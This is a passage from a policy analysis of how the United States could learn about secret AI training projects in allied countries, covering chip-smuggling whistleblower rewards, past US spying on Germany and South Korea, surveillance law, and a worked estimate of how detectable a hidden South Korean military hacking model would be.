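A second bill would pay people to report smuggling. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and in June the House had yet to act on it. Fines would fund the rewards, and an informant whose original information led the government to collect a fine of more than $1 million would receive 10% to 30% of it. Foreigners would qualify too, and informants could sue employers who retaliated,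 according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

The bill is modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward program for reports of financial crime, which has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade, according to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank. IAPS supports the bill because it thinks the Commerce Department seriously lacks the ability to enforce its own rules.

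Rewards suit this kind of crime because moving thousands of servers takes warehouse workers, drivers and bookkeepers, any of whom could report it. One of them could earn between $10 million and $30 million from a $100 million fine. But the government has to collect the fine before it pays the reward, and a shell company in Southeast Asia may have no money within reach of an American court. A driver in Johor might also doubt that American law could protect him from his employer.

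The bill would in effect openly recruit inside sources in friendly countries, but only to report violations of export law. An engineer who revealed that an allied government was using properly licensed chips for a secret military model would not be reporting a violation, and so would receive no share of a fine.

### Wide exports or tight limits

The Middle East Institute argues for selling to friends on a large scale. It sees the competition with China as a "compute marathon" that the side with the most computing power will win, and wants the United States to build in the Gulf as well as at home. *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (The National, 2025) quotes the Emirati ambassador to Washington calling the 2025 approvals a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership". Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, wants the United States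 to export its computing power, "just not to China". Wide exports also help with monitoring, because a country that buys its chips from Nvidia rather than Huawei leaves records in California instead of Shenzhen.

The argument for tighter limits is that smuggled chips have reached China. CNAS estimated that smuggling supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, and possibly as much as 40%. Fedasiuk's rule is hard to apply when the buyer appears to be from Singapore or Thailand, and each additional reseller adds another warehouse for the Commerce Department to inspect. Since Trump returned to office, the government has charged seventeen defendants in six investigations. This enforcement is real but small relative to the smuggling, if Epoch's estimate is even roughly right.

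G42 and Humain are large, well known and hoping to buy many more American chips, so they have much more to lose from a smuggling scandal than an obscure cloud company does. Selling to a few such customers and inspecting them without warning would probably result in fewer chips being smuggled to China than selling through dozens of resellers. But both companies are close to their governments. If an Emirati or Saudi ministry wanted a secret model, it could ask one of them to train it without moving any chips from their licensed locations.

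## American intelligence inside allied governments and laboratories

Shipping records and location checks can show where an ally's chips are. To learn what the ally does with them, American agencies have to read people's messages or find someone willing to tell them. They have done both inside allied governments, as two large leaks and a German court case show. No public record shows an American inside source in an allied AI program. There may well be some, since the CIA recruited inside Taiwan's nuclear institute and has good reason to be interested in AI, but this is a presumption.

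### Chancellor Merkel's phone

In October 2013, after months of disclosures from the former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor Edward Snowden, German media reported that the agency had been monitoring Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Accounts differ on when this began. OSW's *The NSA* (2014), from a Warsaw research institute, reports that the Americans tapped her predecessor, Gerhard Schröder, from 2002 and Merkel later. AICGS's *Why Spy on Merkel?* (2013) reports that they monitored Merkel's phone for eleven years. It also describes joint NSA and CIA teams working from secure rooms on top of the US embassy in Berlin, very close to her office.

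It is unclear how much the United States learned from monitoring Chancellor Angela Merkel's phones. The German Federal Government's *Data Monitoring* reports that Merkel kept one phone for her work as party leader and used encrypted phones and secure landlines for state business. She suggested it was no coincidence that the monitored phones were the unencrypted ones. But in 2015 WikiLeaks published what it said were NSA summaries of her conversations about the Greek debt crisis, which was state business. Germany's federal prosecutor investigated the tapping for a year, then dropped the case because he lacked evidence that would stand up in court. President Barack Obama had promised Merkel that the United States was not listening and would not in future, but he did not deny that it had listened before.

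Merkel said "spying among friends" was unacceptable, and she stood by the complaint when she testified to a parliamentary inquiry, as Moulson reported for the Associated Press. Her government discussed a "no-spy" agreement with Washington, but the two sides never reached one, according to DW's *Merkel testifies on NSA spying affair*. The inquiry also embarrassed Germany, because its own foreign intelligence service turned out to have been spying on friendly countries for years.

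In January 2014 Obama announced that the United States would stop monitoring the leaders of close allies unless it had a "compelling national security purpose". A secret allied project to build a dangerous AI model would easily fit that exception.

In June 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with Verizon, which carried some of its communications, partly because it feared American spying. The following month it expelled the CIA's station chief in Berlin after investigators uncovered two suspected American spies in less than a week, SecurityWeek reported. According to The Washington Times (2014), a former US official called the expulsion extraordinary, since countries that expel CIA officers are usually unfriendly.

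A clerk in the German foreign intelligence service sold the CIA more than 200 documents. German investigators caught him after he also offered his services to the Russians, and in 2016 a Munich court sentenced him to eight years in prison. His case is the clearest recent proof that the CIA pays sources inside a treaty ally's government. Germany kept cooperating with American intelligence afterward because it relied on the Americans for warnings of terrorist attacks.

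### South Korea's artillery shells

In early 2023 the United States asked South Korea for artillery ammunition. South Korea had a policy of not arming countries at war, and its officials suspected that the shells would go to Ukraine. Their private discussion became public in April, when news organizations found secret Pentagon documents that Jack Teixeira, a Massachusetts Air National Guardsman, had posted online.

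According to Bertrand and Atwood's *Pentagon leak reveals South Korean officials discussing US request for ammunition*, one document described a conversation between two senior officials "in remarkable detail". Yi Mun-hui, the presidential secretary for foreign affairs, said the government "was mired in concerns" about where the shells would end up. His boss, National Security Adviser Kim Sung-han, suggested selling 330,000 rounds to Poland instead, the Taipei Times reported. The Americans also learned that a third official had promised a final position by March 2, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023), and that the officials feared President Joe Biden would telephone President Yoon Suk-yeol before they had one. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the information came from signals intelligence (intercepted communications). It is not publicly known which phone, room or computer the Americans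 were monitoring.

South Korea reacted very differently from Germany. Kim Tae-hyo, the deputy national security adviser, called the information "untrue" and "altered", according to Inquirer News' *South Korea says leaked US intel document ‘untrue’ amid US spying allegations* (2023), and the two countries' defense ministers agreed that many of the documents were fake. Seoul expelled nobody, and Yoon went to Washington two weeks later as planned and obtained a larger role for South Korea in planning for the use of American nuclear weapons. The departures of Yi and Kim Sung-han are poor evidence of the leak's effect, because both had left their posts at the end of March, before the leak became news, according to KED Global's *South Korea to Probe Circumstances Around Reported Leak of Classified U.S. Documents*.

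Dependence probably explains part of the difference. Yoon wanted a stronger American security commitment that month, and a public quarrel would have put it at risk. A patron can therefore expect its most dependent allies to tolerate a good deal of spying, but also to deny what the spying reveals. If Washington confronted Seoul with an intercepted conversation about a secret AI project, Seoul could again say that someone had altered it.

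The intercepts gave the kind of early warning a monitoring system needs, because American officials learned of the Korean doubts before the South Korean government had decided how to answer. The officials also knew whom to listen to, because a U.S. request had started the discussion. They would have no such starting point for an AI project they had never heard of, and its engineers would mostly talk to one another on a company's internal network.

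The United States probably does not spy on all its allies equally. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will Pentagon leak sour US relationship with its allies?*, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have agreed not to spy on each other. If they keep to that agreement, the United States has to ask the British and Canadian governments about AI work in their countries. It has made no such promise to South Korea, Japan, France or Germany.

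### Visiting researchers and the "sensitive country" list

Foreign scientists who work in American laboratories reveal a lot about what their countries can do and want to do. The CIA first approached Chang Hsien-yi, its future informant in Taiwan, while he was at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The US Energy Department runs Oak Ridge and sixteen other national laboratories, which do research on AI and quantum computing as well as nuclear energy and own some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

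In January 2025 the department added South Korea to its list of sensitive countries, effective April 15. A spokesperson told The Korea Times (2025) that a listed country was not necessarily an adversary, and that the United States regularly cooperated with many of the other countries on the list. South Korea is in the lowest category (The Korea Times, *Biden gov't added Korea to lowest 'sensitive country list' category*, 2025). Taiwan and Israel are also listed (The Asia Business Daily, *Is the US Sensitive Country Activation a Warning*).

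Some Koreans took Washington's "sensitive" listing of South Korea as a warning about renewed talk of building nuclear weapons. But American officials told Seoul that Korean researchers had broken security rules during visits or joint projects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs*. Korean reports linked the decision to an employee of a contractor at Idaho National Laboratory, whom security staff stopped from boarding a flight to South Korea with reactor design software. Washington also listed South Korea in the 1980s and 1990s. Seoul says it does not know the reason for those earlier listings, according to *South Korea confirms U.S. 'sensitive' listing not due to foreign policy issues*, though the country's old nuclear weapons program is an obvious guess.

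The listing still allows joint research, but the laboratories have to review Korean visitors and joint projects in advance, which takes time and probably discourages some scientists from applying. South Korea's science minister valued the affected research at about 12 billion won, or $8 million, though The Asia Business Daily's *[Deep Tech] Leading Research?* suggests the true figure is higher. South Korean officials said the Americans had assured them that cooperation would continue, but the published figures do not show whether fewer researchers have come.

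These reviews both help and hinder monitoring. American officials learn from each application who a researcher works for and what he wants to study. But a researcher who stays in Seoul because the paperwork is too slow won't mention to an American colleague over lunch what his friends are working on. The department designed the list to stop American knowledge from leaving the country, but it may also reduce what Americans learn about South Korea.

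Government AI institutes are another point of contact. Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and several other governments have institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and these institutes have run joint exercises. In an early 2025 exercise, they tested two published models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. A later exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for fraud, hacking and leaks of private data.

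Such exercises help an institute learn how skilled its partners are and which dangers they worry about. They reveal little about secret projects because the participants choose which models to test, and usually choose ones that anyone can download. So far, access to unreleased models has mostly meant allies examining American ones, and Washington restricted that access in September 2026. American officials have no known arrangement to test a Korean or Japanese model before its release. They could ask for such an arrangement in return for giving the ally earlier access to American models. This would be a modest request, and a refusal would be informative.

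### South Korea's new espionage law

Informants in South Korea now run a greater legal risk. The espionage section of the country's Criminal Act used to cover only spying for an "enemy state", which in practice meant North Korea. Passing secrets to China or the United States might have broken laws on military secrets or industrial technology, but it did not count as espionage under that section. The National Assembly expanded the law on February 26, 2026, and the new Article 98-2 took effect on September 13, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's expanded espionage law takes effect* (2026).

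The article applies to anyone who collects, discloses, transfers or brokers state secrets under the direction, inducement "or other communication" of any foreign country. The penalty is three to thirty years in prison (Moon 2026, *Beyond North Korea, Seoul's spy law targets tech theft*). The main worry was China. In 2025 prosecutors had indicted five former Samsung employees over the transfer of memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT. But the law makes no exception for allies, and South Korea's intelligence service welcomed it as a way to protect AI and other technologies.

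Moon warns that the definition of a state secret may be narrow. Even technology that the government has designated as vital to national security and the economy does not automatically qualify. An engineer at a private company who describes its next commercial model to an American diplomat may therefore not be committing espionage, though his employer could still have him prosecuted under trade secret law. An engineer who describes a secret military model almost certainly would be committing espionage, so the law most severely threatens the people Washington would most want to hear from.

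### What American cloud companies must hand over

For years the main law for obtaining foreigners' data from American companies was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Normally, intelligence agencies need a court order naming the target to wiretap someone inside the United States. Under Section 702, a special court approved the government's general procedures once a year. The agencies could then choose foreign targets abroad and order American companies to help, without a judge approving each one. They used it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to Michigan Public (2026). The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on it.

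Section 702 covers companies that store or process customers' data as well as phone and email providers, so it includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2024 Congress extended it to many other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The law clearly covers an allied official's emails on an American cloud. It is much less clear whether the government has ever used it to demand a foreign customer's training logs or model files, which are not communications in the ordinary sense. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's orders are secret when it issues them.

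Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Collection continues because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved new procedures on March 17, and its approvals stay in force after the statute expires. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders to companies also remain binding and that the court can punish companies that refuse to comply. Yahoo refused during a similar gap in 2008 and lost in court, according to the Brennan Center. Unless Congress acts, the authority to collect ends on March 17, 2027.

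Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, want to renew the warrantless surveillance powers before the new Congress meets in January, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Senator Ron Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms. The dispute is about Americans whose messages the agencies collect along with those of foreigners. Many critics want officials to obtain a warrant before searching for those Americans, a rule that would do little to protect a Korean official.

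If Section 702 ends, the government will need an individual order for each target and will have to show the court probable cause to believe that the target is a "foreign power" or an agent of one. A foreign power includes any foreign government and any organization a foreign government directs and controls, so a ministry in Seoul would easily qualify, but a private developer such as Upstage might not. The change would therefore hamper monitoring of allied companies more than of allied governments. Interception abroad, such as at the listening post in Berlin, does not depend on Section 702.

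Another law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, requires American providers to produce data they control even when it is stored in another country. Investigators must use warrants or other criminal procedures, so they need a suspected crime. The act would help in a chip smuggling case, but it would be of little use for monitoring the training of a powerful model in South Korea, which is not a crime under American law.

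None of these powers helps much with files that a customer has encrypted with its own keys, or with a project on Naver's machines. Washington would need an intercept abroad or an inside source to learn about those.

### What an informant could prove

In 1988 American officials in Taiwan could walk into the nuclear institute's hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive fuel, and confirm that it existed, whatever its intended use. An informant in an AI program would mostly have files to share, with little physical evidence of this kind.

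A budget shows how much a project costs and who is paying. If the defense ministry is paying for a model that the government describes as a medical assistant, that is suspicious but not conclusive, because defense ministries buy many kinds of things. Chip allocation records are better evidence. Large data centers use software that assigns chips to teams and records how many each team had and for how long. An analyst can use these records to work out the largest model a team could have trained, but not what the model was for.

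Training logs record what data went into a model and how its performance improved, but the tests and practice tasks would probably be the best evidence of its purpose. Developers improve a model by setting it tasks and rewarding success, so a team building a hacking model has to give it systems to attack. If those included a detailed copy of the control system of a foreign power grid, the ally would have trouble explaining it, though it could still say it was looking for weaknesses to warn the owner about. The work of finding a flaw is the same for defense and attack until somebody uses the flaw, which is why officials and security experts disagreed so sharply about the jailbreak behind the June 2026 order.

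The strongest evidence would be the model itself, because American specialists could run it and measure its abilities without relying on the informant's account. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, but copying that much data out of a secure laboratory unnoticed would be difficult. Whoever did it would be stealing the ally's most valuable secret as well as exposing it.

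All these files are weaker evidence than a hot cell. An informant can forge a log or a budget, and the ally can claim that a genuine one is forged. The ally can also move the model to another machine and delete the original before American inspectors arrive, whereas Taiwan could not get rid of its plutonium plant so quietly. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents, could help against a false claim of forgery. If the informant supplied the fingerprint and inspectors later found a matching file, the ally could not say the informant had invented it, though the inspectors would still need to gain access.

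The Taiwan case differs from AI most in what Washington has to prove. Taiwan's plant broke a promise simply by existing. Allies have made no such promise about AI, so Washington would have to show that a particular model is dangerous or that its owner means harm. If countries agreed to a limit, for example on the number of operations in an undeclared training run, chip records alone would prove a violation, and the informant would not have to know anyone's intentions.

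### Protection for AI whistleblowers

Laws that protect AI workers who report danger are new and mostly narrow. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing employees who report a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the law, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

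The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a broader federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees and would cover reports to Congress. But it would also cover reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology. Under a Korean law written the same way, a worker talking to the CIA would be a security risk, and the law would protect a colleague who reported him rather than the worker himself.

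European Union whistleblower law covers reports of violations of the EU's AI Act, but the act exempts military and national security systems. South Korea protects people who report violations of a long list of laws to their employer, the police, a regulator or the national anti-corruption commission, but it does not list foreign embassies as recipients.

Unsurprisingly, none of these laws protects a worker who goes to another country's government, since whistleblower laws exist to help a state enforce its own rules. A Korean engineer who told American officials about a secret project would have some protection under American law, which grants immunity to people who confidentially give trade secrets to an American official to report a suspected crime. But the project would probably not be a crime in the United States, and American immunity would be no defense in a court in Seoul. In practice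 the engineer would have to rely on what the CIA gave Chang, which was secrecy for as long as it lasted and then help leaving the country.

He could also tell the Korean anti-corruption commission or a newspaper. If the project worried him enough to consider telling the Americans, he might prefer one of these, since it would not make him a foreign agent. The United States might then learn what it wanted from the news, as it has in the past. Strong whistleblower laws in allied countries would therefore help it more than its officials might expect, provided the laws covered military projects.

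### Whether human sources will matter more

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, expects human sources to become more important as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) appeared in the CIA's journal, but the views are his own. He first argues that AI is making satellite analysis and interception cheap enough for many countries to do well, so these methods will give the United States less of an advantage. He compares this with betting on horses. Once every serious gambler had good statistics, the statistics no longer gave anyone an advantage, and an eye for a lame horse became valuable again.

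Second, he argues that if a government used AI to generate ten false phone calls for every real one, an intercept would be nearly useless unless someone inside could say which calls had taken place. Third, AI may make electronic messages less secure, which would favor old methods such as leaving a package for a contact to collect.

Mulligan also thinks AI workers may be unusually open to recruitment, because many of them have mixed feelings about their work. Some will want to help the West beat China. Others care more about the danger AI poses to humanity, and he suggests telling them that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed with care. A Korean engineer who has followed the safety disputes in the American industry may not believe that. Mulligan worries that CIA officers would not recognize valuable AI information, and wants all of them to have basic training in AI.

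Mulligan's own article makes much of the case against relying on human sources. Cameras with facial recognition can record an officer's movements for months, and software can search the recordings for a meeting that nobody noticed at the time. Regular meetings like Chang's in Taipei would be much riskier today. Language models will also help fabricators, because they can invent a plausible organization, colleagues and documents for someone with no connection to a secret project. Intelligence about AI programs is especially easy to fake, because language models are good at producing text such as training logs and test results.

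There may also be fewer people to recruit, because fewer humans will know what a project is doing as AI systems take over more of the work. Mulligan accepts this but says his claim is about the value of each additional piece of human intelligence, which can rise while the total supply falls. That is a reasonable argument for a CIA that wants an edge over its rivals. It is less reassuring for a government that depends on inside sources to warn it of every dangerous project in an allied country, because it may have no source inside some of those projects.

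Mulligan writes mainly about hostile countries, and an ally is in some ways easier to monitor. American engineers install the machines, Korean researchers go to American conferences, and people on both sides have worked for the same companies. Much of what the embassy in Seoul learned about the nuclear program in 1974 came from ordinary conversations with officials who were not spying for anyone. Article 98-2 may make such people more careful, because a treaty official who talked as freely today would have to consider whether a conversation with an American diplomat counted as "other communication" with a foreign country.

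## A hidden training project in South Korea: a worked example

This example is hypothetical, and no public evidence suggests that South Korea has such a project. Suppose a ministry in Seoul secretly trains a large model for military hacking. The training uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, and about 200 people know its purpose. The United States has no right to inspect anything, so American officials can learn of the project only by noticing it from outside or hearing about it from someone inside.

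### How large the project would be

According to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a server with eight H100 chips draws 10,200 watts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The ministry would therefore need about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use, plus some more for cooling. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Colossus 2 runs about 1.5 million H100-equivalents on nearly a gigawatt, and at that ratio 65 megawatts might be enough.

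An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so developers typically get about 40% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives:

100,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

This calculation assumes the chips use 16-bit numbers. According to a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, an H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and leading developers have probably switched to them. If the ministry did the same, it would get about 7 × 10^26.

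Berg and Ho put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at about 4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in mid-2026, at 5 × 10^26. OpenAI used nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra, according to New York Times figures that Michael Parekh (2026) cites in *AI Loops 101*. The Korean run would be smaller than all of these, though not much smaller than Grok 3.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The ministry would have more than three times as much computing as most of those models took, but without Anthropic's methods it would probably end up with a weaker model.

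### What Washington could see of 100,000 chips

The purchase would be the earliest sign. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents is about 43,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or a sixth of the number Nvidia has promised South Korea. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, as Epoch AI notes, so American officials might have to ask several companies before they found the final customer. They could do that without Seoul's help, but would learn only who had bought the chips. If the buyer was a large Korean cloud company, the order would look ordinary. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some chip shipments, but only in those already under investigation.

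Worldwide sales figures would not rule the project out either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to specific owners. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times what the ministry needs. The count is also becoming outdated, because the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Knowing who owns a chip also does not identify who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the cloud company that owns them and does not track which country they are in.

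Cloud records would be much more informative if the ministry rented its chips from an American company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The provider would know who held the account, how many chips the customer used and for how long. At a rough guess of $2 per chip per hour, the bill would be $480 million, which no provider would overlook. Korean cloud companies keep the same kinds of records, but American officials would need an intercept or an inside source to get them.

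Koreans would also hold the electricity records. A training cluster draws about the same power day and night, and engineers at the power company would notice 130 megawatts of new, steady demand. The United States could not get the meter readings without help. They would also be hard to interpret, because smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock.

The United States can photograph sites in South Korea by satellite without permission. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when it was the largest AI data center in the world, according to Epoch AI. A site that size needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI recently estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 105,000 H100-equivalents. If a research group can measure a site of this size in China,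 American intelligence agencies can presumably measure one in South Korea. But Epoch starts with public documents such as permits, so it usually knows where to look. It has located the buildings that house just 15% of the chips in its worldwide count, though it has looked only for large sites.

The harder task would be telling this building from South Korea's other data centers. The ministry's 130 megawatts would be about 1.5% of the data center capacity the country plans to have by 2029. In a satellite image, a data center training a hacking model looks the same as one running a customer service chatbot.

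Some of the staff would leave public traces, because researchers publish papers, travel to American conferences and list their employers online. American officials might notice that a dozen well-known specialists had moved to an obscure institute, but one of the specialists would have to tell them what the group was doing there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claims, but the United States could not interview the ministry's staff without Seoul's consent.

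The cost depends on whether the ministry has to buy everything. Epoch estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, the ministry's site would cost $5 billion, more than South Korea has budgeted for its entire public frontier program, and anyone reading the national accounts might notice it. If the chips were already in place, the extra spending would be mostly salaries and electricity, and the electricity would cost less than $40 million at a rough guess of 12 cents a kilowatt-hour.

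For a project of this size, Washington would very probably know that the chips and the building existed, but it could still easily fail to learn about the project itself.

### Smaller clusters

The outward signs shrink with the number of chips. The table uses the same assumptions as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Cost of a new site |
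|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3.5 × 10^26 | 29 days | $5 billion |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 3.5 × 10^25 | 290 days | $500 million |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 3.5 × 10^24 | 8 years | $50 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly with satellites, but that smaller clusters are much harder to detect. The larger clusters are easier to find because data centers above 5 to 10 megawatts tend to use cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings that are not very large have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small is unusual. A cluster of 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

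Koopmanschap and Barten take their figure for satellites from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers. It found every data center in its test above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and they acknowledge that they are relying on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume one kilowatt per chip. With the newest chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents might draw only six or seven megawatts, which would put the cluster in the size range the program missed.

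Power records would also help less and less. One estimate from 2023, probably too low, put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Between 10,000 and 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts. A cluster of 1,000 chips would draw between 0.1 and 10 megawatts, and hospitals and cold-storage warehouses use electricity in a similar way.

The sale of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4,300 B200 chips, would still leave records, but the order would be unremarkable in a country buying hundreds of thousands of chips. The smallest cluster would need about 430 B200s, fewer than the startup Motif used. A $50 million project would be hard to spot in any ministry's budget, and it would employ fewer people who could talk about it.

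All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected, although they think the larger one would be hard to hide.

The importance of the smaller clusters depends on what they can train. Ten thousand H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 operations in under ten months, and most of this year's Claude models took fewer operations than that. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^25 in the same time.

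In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that whether it is depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He supposed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, in which case a developer using them would still need about 10^26 operations to match it. Nesov's numbers are guesses, but his point is fair, because McCandlish's statement covers most Claude models and the strongest may well be the exceptions.

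The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much compute a government could hide even from a determined search. In its scenario Plan A, the United States and China agree to control AI together and locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, three times the ministry's cluster. The group calculated that a hidden project with that share of the world's compute would need more than a decade to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. A model that is good at hacking would take far less. The group made its calculation before Anthropic's disclosure, and in *Additional research for Plan A* it says its uncertainty about hidden projects is substantial. The 98.5% figure also depends on two governments searching together, but in this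 example Washington would search alone.

An advantage of measuring compute is that outsiders can estimate it from the chips used and the training time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Pretraining loss is closer than compute to what the model can do, but American officials could not learn it without access to the model or to somebody who had tested it.

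### A known data center with an undeclared use

Now suppose American officials know the data center well, and its owner says it runs chatbots for the public. The ministry's engineers use part of it to train the hacking model. The chip count is correct, the building is on every map and the power bill is normal. The chips constantly exchange data during training, but over the site's internal network, which outsiders cannot observe.

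If South Korea had started using its American-built reactors for weapons work, its fuel orders would have revealed it, but a data center can switch from running a chatbot to training a hacking model without any new supplies.

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could check such a site. The operator would keep a register of the work each chip had done. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. The operator would then have to show that too little chip time was left over for a large training run. The ministry's project needs 10 million chip-days. A campus with 400,000 H100-equivalents provides 146 million a year, so the register would have to account for more than 93% of that year's chip-days to rule the project out.

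They also suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. With a low enough limit, each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But like the register, it requires physical access to the site, which the United States would not have without South Korea's consent or a treaty.

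Without that access, Washington would depend on people such as the administrator who assigns the chips to teams. American engineers who service the machines might also hear something. An inside source is more useful here than in a search for an unknown building, because satellite images and sales records would not reveal the project.

### How soon someone might talk

Nuclear weapons programs usually gave insiders years to talk. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that international safeguards, especially before the 1990s, repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites. Even so, other governments discovered those programs, or their own governments abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. A 100-day training run leaves much less time for a late discovery.

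A simple model shows how much the time matters. Suppose each of the 200 insiders has a 0.5% chance of informing the Americans in any given year, and that each decides independently. The chance that one of them stays silent for a year is 0.995. The chance that all 200 do is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one informs. Over t years the chance is:

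1 − 0.995^(200 × t)

This comes to about 22% in three months, 24% during the 100-day run and over 99% in six years.

The number of insiders and the 0.5% are both assumptions. Nobody has measured how often people in secret AI projects inform foreign governments. If each person's yearly chance of informing were 0.1%, the chance that at least one did so would be about 5% in three months and 18% in a year. If it were 2% per person, those figures would be 64% and 98%.

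Preparation adds to the time the project must stay secret. If the ministry first spent two years building a data center, and all 200 people knew the purpose from the start, the chance would rise to about 90% by the end of the run. A smaller project has fewer people who could reveal it. With 50 insiders and 10,000 chips running for 290 days, the chance would be about 18%.

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that staff members decide independently whether to inform. A security service would screen them for loyalty and foreign ties, which would lower the average person's chance of informing and leave a staff of similar people. If one of them would never talk, the others probably would not either. A team that believes its work protects the country from North Korea may keep the secret for years.

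The effect can be large even if the average does not change. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole team is completely loyal and a 50% chance that each member has a 1% yearly chance of informing. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance that someone informs within a year falls from 63% to 43%. Even over six years, that chance rises only to 50%, because a completely loyal team will never inform. Shared feelings can also make several people willing to talk at once, for example after an accident or an order that shocks them.

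American agencies would then need to check the tip, and in 1967 the State Department could not confirm even accurate tips about Dimona. Suppose the agencies needed two months to check a tip about the Korean project and agree on a response. To stop the training run before it finished, they would have to receive the tip within about the first 40 days of the run. If the secret begins with the run, the chance of that is about 10% under the model.

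### What could still be undone

If Washington acted in time, Seoul could shut down the cluster and stop the training. The ministry would probably still have an unfinished model, because developers save copies at intervals in case a run fails.

Stopping the project after the training run would be much harder than stopping Taiwan's nuclear project was in 1988. The United States took away Taiwan's used reactor fuel, but the ministry could give Washington its model and still keep a copy.

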